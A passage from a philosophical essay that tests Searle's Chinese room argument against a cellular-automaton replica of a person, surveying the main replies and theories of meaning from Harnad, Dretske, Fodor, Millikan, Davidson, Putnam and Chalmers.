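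The other rulebook simulates Zhang's brain. Cutrona says that this program has a mind and understands Chinese, and that Searle's ignorance of Chinese is irrelevant. Comparing the two rulebooks is useful because readers who agree that a man copying from a table produces no understanding can easily carry that judgement over to a completely different procedure. Cutrona's argument that the simulation does understand is weaker. He points out that Searle accepts that a physical process in the brain can think, and adds that a computer can simulate any such process. But Searle's objection is that simulating the process doesn't amount to having it.

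Nunes and Antunes (2024), in *Machines of Meaning*, modify Searle's Chinese room so that it closely resembles the cellular automaton. Their rulebook encodes a replica of a person who knows English and Chinese, inside a simulated copy of the room. The man enters the characters into the simulation, works out what happens there and passes on the replica's reply. They conclude that he is only a part of a larger system, assuming that a simulated person is causally the same as a real one. Searle would reject that assumption.

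Encoding a whole body therefore weakens the argument without refuting it. Many people accept the Chinese room because matching squiggles to squiggles seems nothing like what goes on in a Chinese speaker's head. The replica has a counterpart for everything that goes on there, down to the chemistry. Anyone who denies that the replica understands must explain why this correspondence isn't enough for understanding, without relying on the crudeness of the rulebook.

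### The man and the system

According to the *systems reply*, perhaps the most common response to Searle, the man doesn't understand Chinese because he is only one part of a system that does. That system consists of the man, the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored characters. In the desert example, it consists of the man, the rule and the stones.

Searle says he is almost embarrassed to answer the claim that a person and some bits of paper could together understand what the person doesn't, because it seems to him so implausible. In his answer, he supposes that the man memorises the rulebook and all the characters, does the calculations in his head and works outdoors. The system now contains nothing that isn't in the man, and he still understands no Chinese. The man in the desert could likewise pick up his stones and keep the entire grid in his memory. He would have to remember something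 like 10³⁰ bits for the woman's body alone, but Searle's argument concerns what is possible in principle.

Searle adds that the systems reply would give minds to far too many things. A stomach takes in food, processes it and produces something else, and an observer could treat the food as information. If an input, an output and a program between them were enough for understanding, stomachs would understand. This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks those three things are enough. It is weaker against someone who requires a system to match a Chinese speaker's whole body under a code settled in advance, because a stomach doesn't meet that requirement.

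*The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym* (Copeland, 1993) argues that Searle's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise. Searle's premise is that no amount of symbol manipulation enables the man to understand, and his conclusion is that no amount of symbol manipulation by the man enables the system to understand. Copeland compares this to a firm that may have sold plenty of pyjamas to Korea even if its cleaner has never sold any there.

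Copeland thinks the story about memorising fills the gap only if two more premises are added: that the system is now part of the man, and that if a man can't do something, no part of him can. Copeland attacks the second premise with a thought experiment. Researchers kidnap a man and imprint a program on a small area of his cortex, without harming his other abilities. The program proves theorems in a branch of logic he has never studied. They wire this area to a screen that shows him the proofs, but he doesn't understand them. Part of him can therefore prove theorems that he can't.

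Searle might reply that proving theorems is only a formal performance, and that his principle still holds for understanding. Copeland doubts that any such restriction would work, and mentions a liver induced to emulate a brain. Searle would have to accept a version of this example in which the liver acquires not just a program but all the causal powers of a Chinese speaker's brain. By his own standard, the liver would then understand Chinese, although the man whose liver it is would not. If Searle says that the liver is inside the man but not really part of him, a defender of the replica can say the same of the grid in the man's memory.

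Copeland argues that the man could be ignorant whether or not someone in the system understands. He doesn't claim that the system understands, and he agrees with Searle that supporters of the systems reply beg the question if they simply assert that it does.

### A woman in the pattern

Applied to the grid, the systems reply implies that the whole grid understands. This is odd, because the grid encodes a chair and a cup as well as a woman, and nobody thinks that a real room speaks Chinese because there is a Chinese speaker in it. Supporters of the *virtual mind reply* avoid this problem by saying that a running program may create a new mind, distinct from both the operator and the whole system. A games console can run two characters with quite different abilities, neither of whom is the console. In the desert, the woman would be the one who understands, and she would be a pattern in the stones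 as a glider is a pattern in the cells.

The philosopher David Cole argued for this reply by imagining that people outside the Chinese room ask personal questions, such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't give Searle's height or breakfast. The program might also answer in Korean, and those answers might show different memories and beliefs and no knowledge of Chinese. If there are minds behind these answers, there are two, and neither can be Searle, because he produces both sets of answers. The grid already contains a case like this, since the same man moves the stones for both the woman and her friend, who might disagree about whether Paris is worth visiting.

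Searle had considered a similar idea in 1980, that the man who has memorised everything contains one subsystem for English and another for Chinese. He replied that the two are nothing alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". This describes a rulebook for conversation reasonably well, but it fits the replica less well, because the woman's encoded brain carries traces of encoded meals, and her use of the word depends on them. Searle would say that the traces are only more squiggles, but he would then be relying on his third premise and not on anything the Chinese subsystem visibly lacks.

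Roger Penrose finds the virtual mind reply very hard to believe for a different reason. He imagines the room enlarged to the size of India, with Indians doing the processing, and thinks it very implausible that their work would produce a disembodied understanding without affecting their own consciousness. In a story that favors the reply, Cole imagines that each of his neurons is conscious and fully aware of what it does. The neurons would find it just as implausible that together they produce someone who understands English, and they would be wrong. Each story is good at producing its intended intuition, which is a reason not to put much weight on either. Cole's argument does support the conditional claim that if running the grid creates any understanding of Chinese, that understanding belongs to the woman and not to the man.

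Robert Verrill, a Dominican friar who trained as a mathematician, in effect denies that the pattern contains a woman who could understand anything. In the essay published by Mind Matters, he uses the Game of Life to argue that computers can't think. Enthusiasts reason that a universal Turing machine can do anything a conventional computer can, and that Life can do anything a universal Turing machine can, so if computers will one day have thoughts, Life could too. Verrill uses the same equivalence to argue that because Life could never have thoughts, conventional computers never could either.

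To defend his premise about Life, Verrill looks for something in it that might think. He first rules out single cells. A cell's eight neighbours have 256 possible arrangements, but Conway's rule sorts these into only three kinds: three neighbours on, two, or any other number. Nothing that can distinguish only three situations has thoughts. He then rules out larger patterns by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that one shouldn't believe in more things than one needs to explain the facts. The states of the individual cells already explain everything that happens on the grid, so there is no need to believe in patterns as well. Daniel Dennett thinks the razor doesn't apply here. Verrill replies that Dennett exempts the patterns only because otherwise nothing in Life could think.

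The razor also removes something Verrill's argument needs. A universal Turing machine in Life is a pattern too, and without it he cannot extend his argument from Life to conventional computers. The same reasoning applies to real people. If a complete account of the woman's atoms explains every movement she makes, the razor removes her as well, unless she is something over and above her atoms. Verrill may believe that she is, but then his argument depends on that belief rather than on the Game of Life.

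Verrill's argument also works only if "can do anything" includes having thoughts as well as computing. Computational functionalists will accept that whatever does the computation also has the thoughts, but they are the people he disagrees with. Anyone who thinks, like Searle, that the material matters could hold that stones never think and leave open whether some electronic machine might.

### Coffee, cameras and water pipes

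Supporters of the *robot reply* agree that nothing in the original room understands Chinese. They suggest putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it could connect the word for hamburger with actual hamburgers, much as a child does.

Searle notes that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that understanding isn't just a matter of manipulating symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but nobody has told him so. He still matches characters only by their shapes, and the camera just gives him more characters to match.

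The replica's case is different because her surroundings are inside the grid, and no camera connects her to the desert outside it. Encoded light bounces off an encoded cup into an encoded eye, and the rule that updates her brain also updates the cup. A defender of the replica can therefore give her a world without conceding that she needs anything besides the rule and the starting pattern. But Searle's answer still applies, since to him the cup is only more stones. Supporters of the robot reply should also be troubled, because they wanted contact with real hamburgers. Whether encoded hamburgers would be enough depends on how words come to refer to things.

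Jerry Fodor defended a version of the robot reply in 1980. He accepted that running the same program as a brain isn't enough to have beliefs, but thought that the right causal connections with the world might be. He also thought that a little man in the robot's head isn't the right kind of connection. In the desert, every connection between the cup and the eye depends on a man. An array of real cells would work without him, so someone who shares Fodor's worry has a reason to judge the desert and the array differently, even though both follow the same rule.

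The replica most resembles the machine in the *brain simulator reply*. That machine's program simulates every neuron firing at the synapses of a Chinese speaker's brain while the speaker reads and answers the questions. According to this reply, if the speaker understands, the machine must too.

Searle first remarks that this is an odd proposal from believers in strong AI, since he thought they held that we can understand the mind without knowing how the brain works. He then imagines the man operating water pipes instead of manipulating characters, with a connection for every synapse in the speaker's brain. When a question arrives, the man looks up which valves to open and close, and after all the right "firings" the answer comes out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argues that the two together don't understand it either, because the man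 could carry out the whole process in his imagination and still not understand Chinese. In Searle's view, the simulation copies the formal structure of the firings but leaves out the causal properties of the brain that produce thoughts.

The replica's code covers every atom, while the water-pipe simulation stops at the synapses, but Searle doesn't think the extra detail would produce understanding. He thinks of understanding as a biological product like milk, and a simulation of lactation produces no milk, however many molecules it includes. Understanding could instead be more like a calculation, where working out a sum on paper does give the sum. The water-pipe example doesn't help to decide between the two comparisons.

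The water pipes also provide weaker evidence than the room did. Searle could report that he understood no Chinese in the room, but nobody can report what it is like to be a system of pipes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he is now relying on the intuition behind Leibniz's mill, that waterworks just don't understand things. A visitor to an enormously enlarged brain would see only squirts of chemicals and might well have the same intuition about the brain.

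Searle also considers combining all these additions in a robot that behaves just like a person and has a simulation of a whole human brain in its head. He agrees that anyone who met it would find it irresistible to credit it with thoughts, but he says we would stop once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. We know from the start how the replica works, so by this reasoning we should never credit it with thoughts. But knowing that a program is responsible counts against the replica only if we have already accepted that programs can't produce understanding.

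### Whether rules alone could be enough

Copeland's objection concerns the one system in the room, whereas Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, asks how a story about one room could establish anything about syntax in general. He sets the argument out in steps and finds that it all depends on the claim that if the man in the story lacks the mental states of a Chinese speaker, then syntax is not sufficient for mental content. Searle needs this claim to hold in every possible world.

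Shaffer describes a world in which Searle's argument fails. That world is just like ours, except perhaps that its laws of nature make meaning emerge from any sufficiently rich system of syntax. A man whose rulebook isn't rich enough still understands nothing there, as Searle says, but richer systems do understand. Shaffer sees no contradiction in this, and points out that other properties, such as liquidity, emerge from things that lack them. He also thinks he avoids the fault in the usual systems reply, because he doesn't have to assert that anyone or anything in the room understands Chinese.

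Searle could answer that in such a world syntax produces meaning only together with a law of nature, so syntax by itself still isn't enough. Strong AI, as he defines it, is the view that thinking is nothing more than manipulating symbols. That answer would save his third premise but make it much less relevant to the replica, because if our world had such a law and the woman's pattern were rich enough, she would understand Chinese even though strong AI was false. Shaffer gives no evidence that our world has such a law, though the Chinese room isn't evidence against one either.

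The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland argued against the third premise with an analogy. Suppose someone waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic waves. He would be wrong, and our impression that shuffled symbols produce no understanding might be wrong in the same way. Searle replied that magnets have physical powers, while symbols as such have none except to bring about the program's next step when the machine is running. He argued that syntax in the abstract can't cause anything, and that if the Churchlands mean the physics of the machine instead, they have abandoned strong AI, which holds that the physics doesn't matter.

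David Chalmers answered this reasoning in 1996 with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so implementing a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The argument fails because it moves from a claim about the written recipe to a conclusion about carrying it out. A cook who follows the recipe can make something crumbly even though the page has no crumbs. Similarly, a machine can add two and two by running a program that can't do so as written text. Searle's first premise is about programs, but the replica is a *running* pattern, which in the desert consists of real stones that someone moves.

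The parody shows that the three premises alone don't settle what a running program can do. But Searle can fairly reply that a recipe specifies its ingredients. Following the same steps with sand and gravel won't make a cake, whereas a program can run on anything that can carry the symbols. Running it therefore guarantees only what all the systems that can run it have in common. Stones, water pipes and silicon chips share no chemistry, but when they run the same program they share a pattern in which certain states cause certain others. Searle dismisses this pattern as a "formal shadow" of what happens in a brain, while Chalmers thinks it is enough for a mind.

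## Whether the argument also covers dynamical systems and brains

Searle's argument is about programs, which manipulate symbols. But one can describe the replica without mentioning symbols, much as a physicist describes a pendulum. If that description is just as accurate, the argument may not apply to the replica, or it may also apply to brains.

### States and a law of change

A *dynamical system* consists of a set of possible states, called its state space, and a law that says how the state changes over time. A pendulum's state is a pair of numbers, its angle and how fast the angle is changing, and its law is a differential equation. Where time moves in steps, the law is a function f that takes each state to the next:

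s(t+1) = f(s(t))

A cellular automaton is a discrete dynamical system of this kind. Its state is the configuration of the whole grid, and f applies the rule to every cell at once. A 10-by-10 Life grid whose opposite edges are joined has 2¹⁰⁰ configurations, about 1.3×10³⁰, and f takes each to exactly one successor. A lone blinker cycles between two configurations.

Describing the replica as a dynamical system does little by itself to answer Searle's argument. The man in the desert carries out f whether we call his stones symbols or states, and the label doesn't help him understand Chinese. A more promising reply is that minds belong to a special class of dynamical systems that don't process symbols.

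### The steam governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in the 1990s that minds belong to such a class. His best-known example is the governor that James Watt used to keep steam engines turning at a steady speed while the steam pressure and the load varied. The engine turns a spindle fitted with two hinged arms that have weights on their ends. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage narrows the steam valve, which slows the engine. A programmer might instead write a loop that measures the speed, compares it with the target, calculates a correction, adjusts the valve and starts again, but Watt's governor has no such steps.

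If θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical and ω is the engine's speed, the arms obey

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

where n depends on the gearing, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r measures friction. At a constant speed, the arms settle where cos θ = g/(l n²ω²), so a faster engine holds them higher. The engine's speed depends in turn on θ, through the valve. Each quantity is always changing the other, and at no point does measuring stop and calculating begin.

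Van Gelder concluded that the governor works without symbols or representations, and proposed that human cognition resembles the governor more than the programmer's loop. One psychological model he cited treats a decision as a set of preferences that rise and fall continuously until one crosses a threshold.

Some critics think the governor does have representations. William Bechtel argued that the arm angle represents the engine's speed, because the valve mechanism uses it to respond to that speed. Isaac, in *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, thinks opponents of computational theories have relied too much on intuitions about simple devices like the governor. He recommends comparing cognition with analog computers, such as the MONIAC, which modelled a national economy with flowing water. The MONIAC changes continuously and has no 0s and 1s, but it is still a computer. *Dynamics in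 Cognitive Science* calls the idea of a categorical opposition between dynamics and computation "deeply misguided".

Van Gelder's view technically escapes Searle's argument, because a system without symbols can't manipulate them, but it doesn't explain where meaning comes from. Nobody thinks the governor understands steam, and it's no clearer how adding equations would produce understanding than how adding rules would.

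Van Gelder's view also makes it harder to count the replica as a dynamical system. He counted a system as dynamical only if distances between its states make a systematic difference to its behaviour, as when a slightly faster engine lifts the arms slightly higher. A Life cell is either on or off. He regarded a digital computer that simulates a dynamical system as a tool for calculating what the system does, not as another example of one. That would rule out a replica run by a computer in the grid. A direct grid qualifies more plausibly, because it can have quantities, such as the density of a lattice gas, that depend on the states of many cells and vary by small degrees.

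### The Chinese gym

Neural networks seemed to offer another way to avoid Searle's argument. An artificial neural network consists of simple units that send one another signals along connections of different strengths. Training adjusts these strengths until the network gives the right outputs. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, argued that these networks transform patterns of activity rather than apply rules to symbols, so the Chinese room argument doesn't apply to them.

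Searle answered in his 1990 article for *Scientific American* by replacing the room with a gym full of men who speak only English. Together they do the work of all the units and connections in a network and produce correct Chinese answers. Searle says the system as a whole still has no way to learn what the words mean. He adds that a machine that works one step at a time can compute anything a parallel machine can, so if one man doesn't understand Chinese merely by doing the computation, a gym full of men doesn't either.

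An array of real cells is like the gym, with cells in place of men, while the man in the desert does the same work one stone at a time. Searle's equivalence shows that the two compute the same thing, but not that they are alike in every way that could matter to a mind, and Searle doesn't claim that they are. He accepts that a big enough gym might have mental features that none of its members has, but argues that the computation would not produce them. The gym therefore challenges computational functionalism, but leaves open whether a particular array of cells understands anything.

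Churchland and Churchland reply that no neuron in a brain understands English, although the whole brain does. They also object to the size of the gym. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with over 10³ connections. A model with one person for every neuron and a child running along every connection would need at least 10¹⁴ people, the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. They think that if someone built such a system and faithfully copied all the brain's pathways, we should assume that it thinks unless we learn otherwise. Their figure shows why picturing a single gym is a poor guide to what a brain-sized system would be like, but it doesn't refute an argument about what is possible in principle.

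Their case of the man who waves a magnet in a dark room, which they call the luminous room, also concerns the limits of imagination. They give the man an argument modelled on Searle's:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for luminance.

He concludes that electricity and magnetism are not sufficient for light. This might have seemed convincing in 1864, when James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light is an electromagnetic wave. A magnet that moves up and down once a second does produce electromagnetic waves, but they are 300,000 kilometres long and their frequency is about 10¹⁵ times too low for the eye to detect. The dark room is therefore no evidence against Maxwell. For the same reason, failing to notice understanding in a room of symbols is weak evidence that there is none.

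The analogy gives less support to the claim that symbols *do* produce meaning. Maxwell had calculated that his waves would travel at about the measured speed of light, but no comparable result connects rules for symbols with meaning. The Churchlands don't claim one exists. They agree with Searle that the Chinese room understands nothing, but deny that he can know his third premise is true in advance of research.

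### The parity objection

The observation that neurons don't understand English can be developed into an argument of its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the inventor Ray Kurzweil said that Searle's reasoning would show that human brains understand nothing, since they work by manipulating things like neurotransmitter concentrations, which are meaningless in themselves. Set out in steps, the objection is:

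1. Neurons change state according to fixed physical laws, and no neuron understands anything.
2. Suppose that if a system's parts change by fixed laws and don't understand anything, the system's states have no meaning.
3. Then the states of a brain have no meaning.
4. But some of them do, as when the woman drinking coffee thinks about Paris.
5. So the supposition in step 2 is false.

The argument works against anyone who concludes that the replica can't mean anything because they find only switching in the grid's cells. It doesn't show that the replica does mean something, since brains could have some further feature that grids lack.

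Searle thinks they do. He never relied on step 2, because his premise is about symbols, not lawful change in general. On his view, physical laws only *describe* what a brain does, whereas a program is *defined* by its rules. In his 1990 lecture *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he compares the brain to a nail. One can calculate how far a nail will go into a board from the force of the hammer and the density of the wood, but the nail doesn't calculate anything. Similarly, a program can simulate a hurricane without explaining what drives a real one. He says that anything with a mind must match the causal powers of a brain, and that a program lacks those powers.

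Searle thinks a brain gets those powers from its specific biochemistry. His example in *Scientific American* is thirst. At least some kinds of thirst arise when a peptide called angiotensin II makes certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire.

Churchland and Churchland ask which of the brain's powers Searle means. Brains can also smell bad when they rot and harbour kuru, a fatal disease that the Churchlands attribute to a virus. Nobody thinks an artificial mind would have to do these things, which they compare to requiring an aeroplane to lay eggs. They argue that only the powers relevant to thinking matter, and that we can identify those only by investigating how brains think. They mention an artificial retina made by Carver Mead and his colleagues at Caltech, but don't claim that it sees. Its silicon circuits respond to light much as a cat's retina does, without any neurochemicals.

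Searle's distinction between laws and rules also fails to separate an array of real cells from a brain. In the same lecture, he says that a mechanical computer isn't literally following rules. So in the array, a cell turns on because of voltages or springs, and Conway's rule describes the result, just as physical laws describe a neuron. The distinction does separate a program on paper from anything physical. But the array and the brain both have causal powers, and Searle still needs to explain why only the brain's are of the right kind.

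### If the universe is a grid

The German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse proposed in the 1960s that our universe is a cellular automaton, and the American computer scientist Edward Fredkin argued for decades that space, time and every physical quantity are ultimately discrete. The physicist Stephen Wolfram also thinks that a simple rule underlies physics, although he prefers a changing network to a fixed grid. No direct evidence supports any of these proposals, and Bell's theorem makes an ordinary local grid very hard to defend.

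Suppose physicists found convincing evidence that the physical world is a cellular automaton. Human neurons would then turn out to be patterns of cells that switch according to one fixed rule. It would be absurd to conclude that nobody had ever thought about Paris, because we knew that people have meaningful thoughts long before we knew what matter is made of. So unless we can refute a hypothesis in physics just by noticing that we think, being a pattern in a cellular automaton is compatible with having meaningful thoughts.

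Searle could accept this and say that the universe's cells have the causal powers to produce minds, while stones in a desert don't. But in such a universe, angiotensin II would be a pattern of switching cells, and its effects on the hypothalamus would be more switching. An array of real cells with the same rule and the same pattern would copy every one of those effects. To deny that the array could understand anything, Searle would have to say that the brain's special power comes from what the universe's cells are in themselves, apart from anything they do. That claim is no longer about the biochemistry of thirst, and nobody could test it by studying peptides.

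### Continuous change and rounding

Known physics treats many quantities as continuous, so one might think that this is the further feature that brains have and grids lack. A simple system shows what rounding does to continuous change. Take a number x between 0 and 1 and replace it with 4x(1 − x), over and over. If x = sin²φ, then

4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²φ cos²φ = sin²(2φ)

so each step doubles the angle φ, along with any error in it. The error in x also roughly doubles, on average. Suppose that a computer stores the starting value with an error of 10⁻¹⁶. After 10 steps the error is about 10⁻¹³, after 30 it is about 10⁻⁷, and after 50 it is about 0.1. A few steps later the computer's value has nothing to do with the true one. Every extra decimal digit buys only three or four more steps.

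Small errors change the overall behaviour much less. From nearly every starting value, x spends about 20% of its time below 0.1 and about 6% between 0.45 and 0.55. A run with a slightly wrong starting value visits different numbers in a different order, but its long-run percentages are the same. In the woman's case, a rounding error might change which word she hesitates over next Tuesday without changing whether she speaks Chinese or likes her coffee bitter.

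Rounding can also destroy the overall behaviour if it is too coarse. Starting from 0.30 and rounding to two decimal places at every step gives

0.30, 0.84, 0.54, 0.99, 0.04, 0.15, 0.51, 1.00, 0, 0, 0, …

and the system is dead after eight steps. The replica therefore needs a grid fine enough to preserve the behaviour that matters, and finding out how fine is a practical problem. Since real brains are noisy, they can't depend on quantities being exact to endless digits.

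If physicists discovered that time moves in steps far too short to notice, the woman's thoughts would still be about Paris. This counts against the view that meaning requires continuity itself, so that even a grid fine enough to behave like a continuous system would lack it.

Every finite deterministic grid ends up in a loop, as the dead run above does. A grid of N two-state cells has only 2ᴺ configurations, so after at most 2ᴺ steps it must return to one it has already been in. Because each configuration has only one successor, the grid then repeats the same loop for ever. For a replica of 10³⁰ bits, this limit is a number with about 3×10²⁹ digits, so the woman could live out her life without any repetition. An infinite grid need never repeat. In Life, for example, a lone glider never returns to where it started. A sealed room of real matter may behave much like a finite grid. If Bekenstein's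 bound limits the room to a finite number of distinguishable states, quantum mechanics implies that, left undisturbed for long enough, it would return arbitrarily close to its starting state.

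## What could give a simulated person's states meaning

Suppose an apple is on the table next to the replica's coffee. Encoded light bounces off it into her encoded eyes, and she says "apple". Her word might refer to the pattern in the grid that the light bounced off. It might refer to apples like ours, which nobody in the grid has ever touched. Or it might refer to nothing and be only the encoding of a noise. The answer depends on what makes any word or thought be about something, and the main theories of this imply different answers for the apple.

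### Symbol grounding

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how the meanings of symbols could belong to a system itself, rather than being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared this problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more characters, so the learner could keep looking them up forever without finding out what any of them means. At least some symbols have to connect with something other than symbols for any of them to have meaning.

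Harnad proposed a hybrid system whose senses produce icons, which keep some of the shape of the sensory input. From these icons, the system learns which features distinguish apples from everything else, and it attaches the name "apple" to those features. Once it has learned some names this way, it can learn others from descriptions. Someone who can already pick out horses and stripes can learn "zebra" by hearing that a zebra is a striped horse.

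The replica seems to have all this. An image of the apple forms on her encoded retina, her visual system classifies it, and the word she says depends on that classification. The case for meaning is stronger for her than for Shakey, a mobile robot with sensors from the early 1970s. Nunes and Antunes point out that human programmers carefully mapped Shakey's symbols to things in the world, whereas whoever sets up the grid only copies atoms and needn't know which of them relate to apples.

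Harnad would still say that the simulated person's symbols are connected only to other symbols. He has argued that sensing can't be symbol manipulation, because a simulated furnace heats nothing and a simulated eye receives no light. No light enters the grid, but if the encoded apple had been a pear, the encoded retina would have been in a different state. In an array of real cells, that dependence is a causal connection between two parts of a physical object. The dispute is then about whether this kind of connection is enough to give her states meaning.

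### Causes and information

Fred Dretske, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), tried to build meaning out of reliable connections. On his definition, a signal r carries the information that a thing s is F if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is what the receiver already knows. A brain state that occurs only when there is an apple in view carries the information that there is an apple in view.

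The replica can meet this condition, although the grid's determinism complicates it. The starting pattern settles whether there will be an apple, so if k included that pattern, the second probability would be 1 and no state could carry information. We have to leave the starting pattern out of k and consider other starting patterns that lead to a pear or an empty plate. The same would be true of real apples if real physics were deterministic, so this is no special objection to grids. The replica's state carries information about the apple pattern because it varies with that pattern.

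But information alone can't account for mistakes. Suppose the woman sees a wax apple in poor light and says "apple". If her word means whatever reliably causes it, it means "apple or wax apple", and she wasn't wrong. Dretske suggested that the meaning is fixed while she is learning the word, when a teacher makes sure that only apples prompt it. Jerry Fodor later offered a solution that doesn't depend on learning. Wax apples cause her to say "apple" only because apples do. If apples stopped causing the word, wax apples would stop too, but if she learned to spot wax apples, real apples would still cause it. Fodor thought that this one-way dependence makes the word mean apples.

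Encoded wax fools the replica only because it looks like an encoded apple, so her word "apple" has the one-way dependence too. That doesn't quite settle whether the word refers to real apples or to patterns in the grid. If someone wired a camera to her optic nerve, real apples would also make her say "apple", and that connection and the one with encoded apples don't seem to depend on each other. In one version of the theory, Fodor also required that some of the things a word refers to have actually caused its use. Inside the grid only patterns have done that, which favours the view that her word refers to patterns, unless we count the apples that the original woman saw before anyone copied her.

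Fodor later strengthened his objection to having a man in the middle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held in 1991 that running a program requires each symbol to directly cause the next, so Searle in his room isn't running the program. Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" of the criticisms of his argument and said that Fodor gave no argument for it. If Fodor was right, the man in the desert isn't running a replica, so there is no simulated person to refer to apples.

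### Function, history and Swampman

Ruth Millikan's teleological theory, from *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), explains mistakes through biology. A frog will snap at a pellet flicked past it. On Millikan's theory, the frog's inner state means food, and not just "small dark moving thing", because snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when the thing was food. Frogs still have the mechanism because it helped their ancestors get food, so snapping at a pellet counts as an error. Similarly, a heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but its function is to pump because pumping kept earlier animals alive.

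So a state needs the right past to have a meaning, but the grid started running only a moment ago. The replica seems to remember eating apples as a child, but she had no childhood and has no ancestors in the grid.

Donald Davidson described a similar case in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing beside it. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends by name, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson nevertheless denied that Swampman recognises anyone, since Swampman has never met these people. He also denied that Swampman means anything by "house", since Swampman didn't learn the sound in circumstances that would give it a meaning. Davidson was concerned with what a person has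 learned and Millikan with natural selection, but Swampman has neither kind of past.

Many people find this hard to believe. If Swampman shouts that a branch is about to fall on you, the obvious explanation is that he saw the branch and wanted to warn you. Davidson could answer with another of his examples, sunburn. A lamp might damage someone's skin in the same way the sun does, but the result isn't sunburn, because sunburn has to come from the sun. The question is whether the meaning of a state depends on its history, as sunburn does, or only on its present condition, as skin damage does.

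Patterns without ancestors are common in the Game of Life. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer models how gliders appear, persist and disappear in grids that start from random configurations. A glider that forms by accident matches one from a Gosper gun cell for cell, and behaves the same way afterwards. How a glider works doesn't depend on where it came from, so a historical theory of meaning can look odd when applied to a grid.

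The replica, though, is not an accident. If her starting pattern came from measurements of a real woman, her words depend on that woman's. If the woman had learned to say "pomme" instead of "apple", the replica would say "pomme" too. This dependence on an original is central to Millikan's account of copying, and it is why a photocopied letter has the same message as the original. The replica's word might then inherit its function from the woman's word, and so refer to the kind of apples the woman grew up with. If so, the replica would be mistaken when she first says "there's an apple on the table", because the thing on the table isn't one of that kind.

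The replica needn't stay mistaken, because what her words refer to could change. Philosophers have imagined kidnappers moving a sleeping woman to a planet where people call a different substance "water". At first her word "water" still refers to the substance back home, but after she has spent years drinking the local substance and talking about it, it plausibly refers to that instead. The replica's word "apple" could likewise gradually come to refer to encoded apples as she buys, bakes and eats them.

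Copying may not carry the function over. A medical atlas depends on real hearts for its details, but nothing in it has the function of pumping blood. The replica is more like a working copy than an atlas, but saying so assumes that what happens in the grid counts as the same kind of working, which Searle denies.

Under historical theories, two grids that match cell for cell can also differ in meaning if one came from a scan and the other from a coincidence. The people in them will make the same remarks forever, but at first only the one from the scan will mean anything by them. Some will find this unacceptable, but these theories don't rule out meaning in grids as such. One could start a grid with encoded bacteria and let it run until something in it evolved to eat encoded apples and talk about them. Its words would have all the history that Davidson and Millikan require.

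### Brains in vats and simulated worlds

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam imagined a brain that has always lived in a vat, wired to a computer that gives it the experiences of an ordinary life. He argued roughly as follows.

1. A word refers to a kind of thing only if there is a suitable causal connection between them.
2. A brain that has always been in a vat has no such connection between its word "vat" and real vats.
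3. So when it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it isn't thinking that it is in a real vat.
4. What it does think is false, because it is not a brain in whatever its word "vat" refers to.

Putnam suggested that the words of a brain in a vat might refer to things in the image, to the electronic impulses that produce its experiences, or to features of the program. If so, the brain's remark that there is an apple in front of it can be true.

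The replica differs from the brain in Putnam's vat example in two ways. She may be a copy of someone who has lived outside the simulation, whereas that brain has always been in the vat. The vat brain is also made of flesh, while the apples it seems to see are generated by a computer. In the grid, the apple and the brain that sees it are patterns in the same cells, under the same rule, so the connection between them looks less like a trick.

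David Chalmers goes further than Putnam in "The Matrix as Metaphysics" (2003) and *Reality+* (2022), arguing that someone who has spent her whole life in a simulation has mostly true beliefs. If she found out, she would learn something surprising about what apples are made of, as people did when they learned that solid tables are mostly empty space, but she would still be right that there are apples. He thinks our ordinary idea of an apple is the idea of something with a certain causal role, so whatever grows, falls, looks red and tastes sweet in the way apples do is an apple. A pattern in the grid has that role, so a lifelong inhabitant's word "apple" refers to the pattern.

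Chalmers also thinks that the meanings of some words, such as "two" and "computer", depend much less on the speaker's surroundings than the meanings of "apple" and "water" do. An inhabitant of a simulation could therefore correctly suspect that she was part of a computation.

A critic will say that a simulated apple isn't sweet and feeds nobody, just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet. Chalmers can answer that the storm does make the people in the simulation wet, in the only sense of "wet" they have ever used. But this answer assumes that there are people in the simulation. His argument is about what the replica's word refers to *if* she means something by it, so anyone who thinks the grid contains only cell-switching can accept all of it and still deny that she means anything.

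### Role in a system

According to *conceptual role* theories, a word gets its meaning from how it connects to a speaker's other words, perceptions and actions. The woman who says "apple" will also say "fruit", expect a crunch, and reach for a knife if she is making a pie. Her replica does the matching things in the grid, so the replica's word has the matching role. That role doesn't depend on the speaker's past, so under these theories the replica's word would have meaning as soon as the grid runs.

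William Rapaport defends an extreme version in the American Philosophical Association's *Philosophy and Computers* (2017): semantics is nothing but syntax. He starts with a system of unexplained marks and some rules for writing new ones. Three of the rules, put into words, are:

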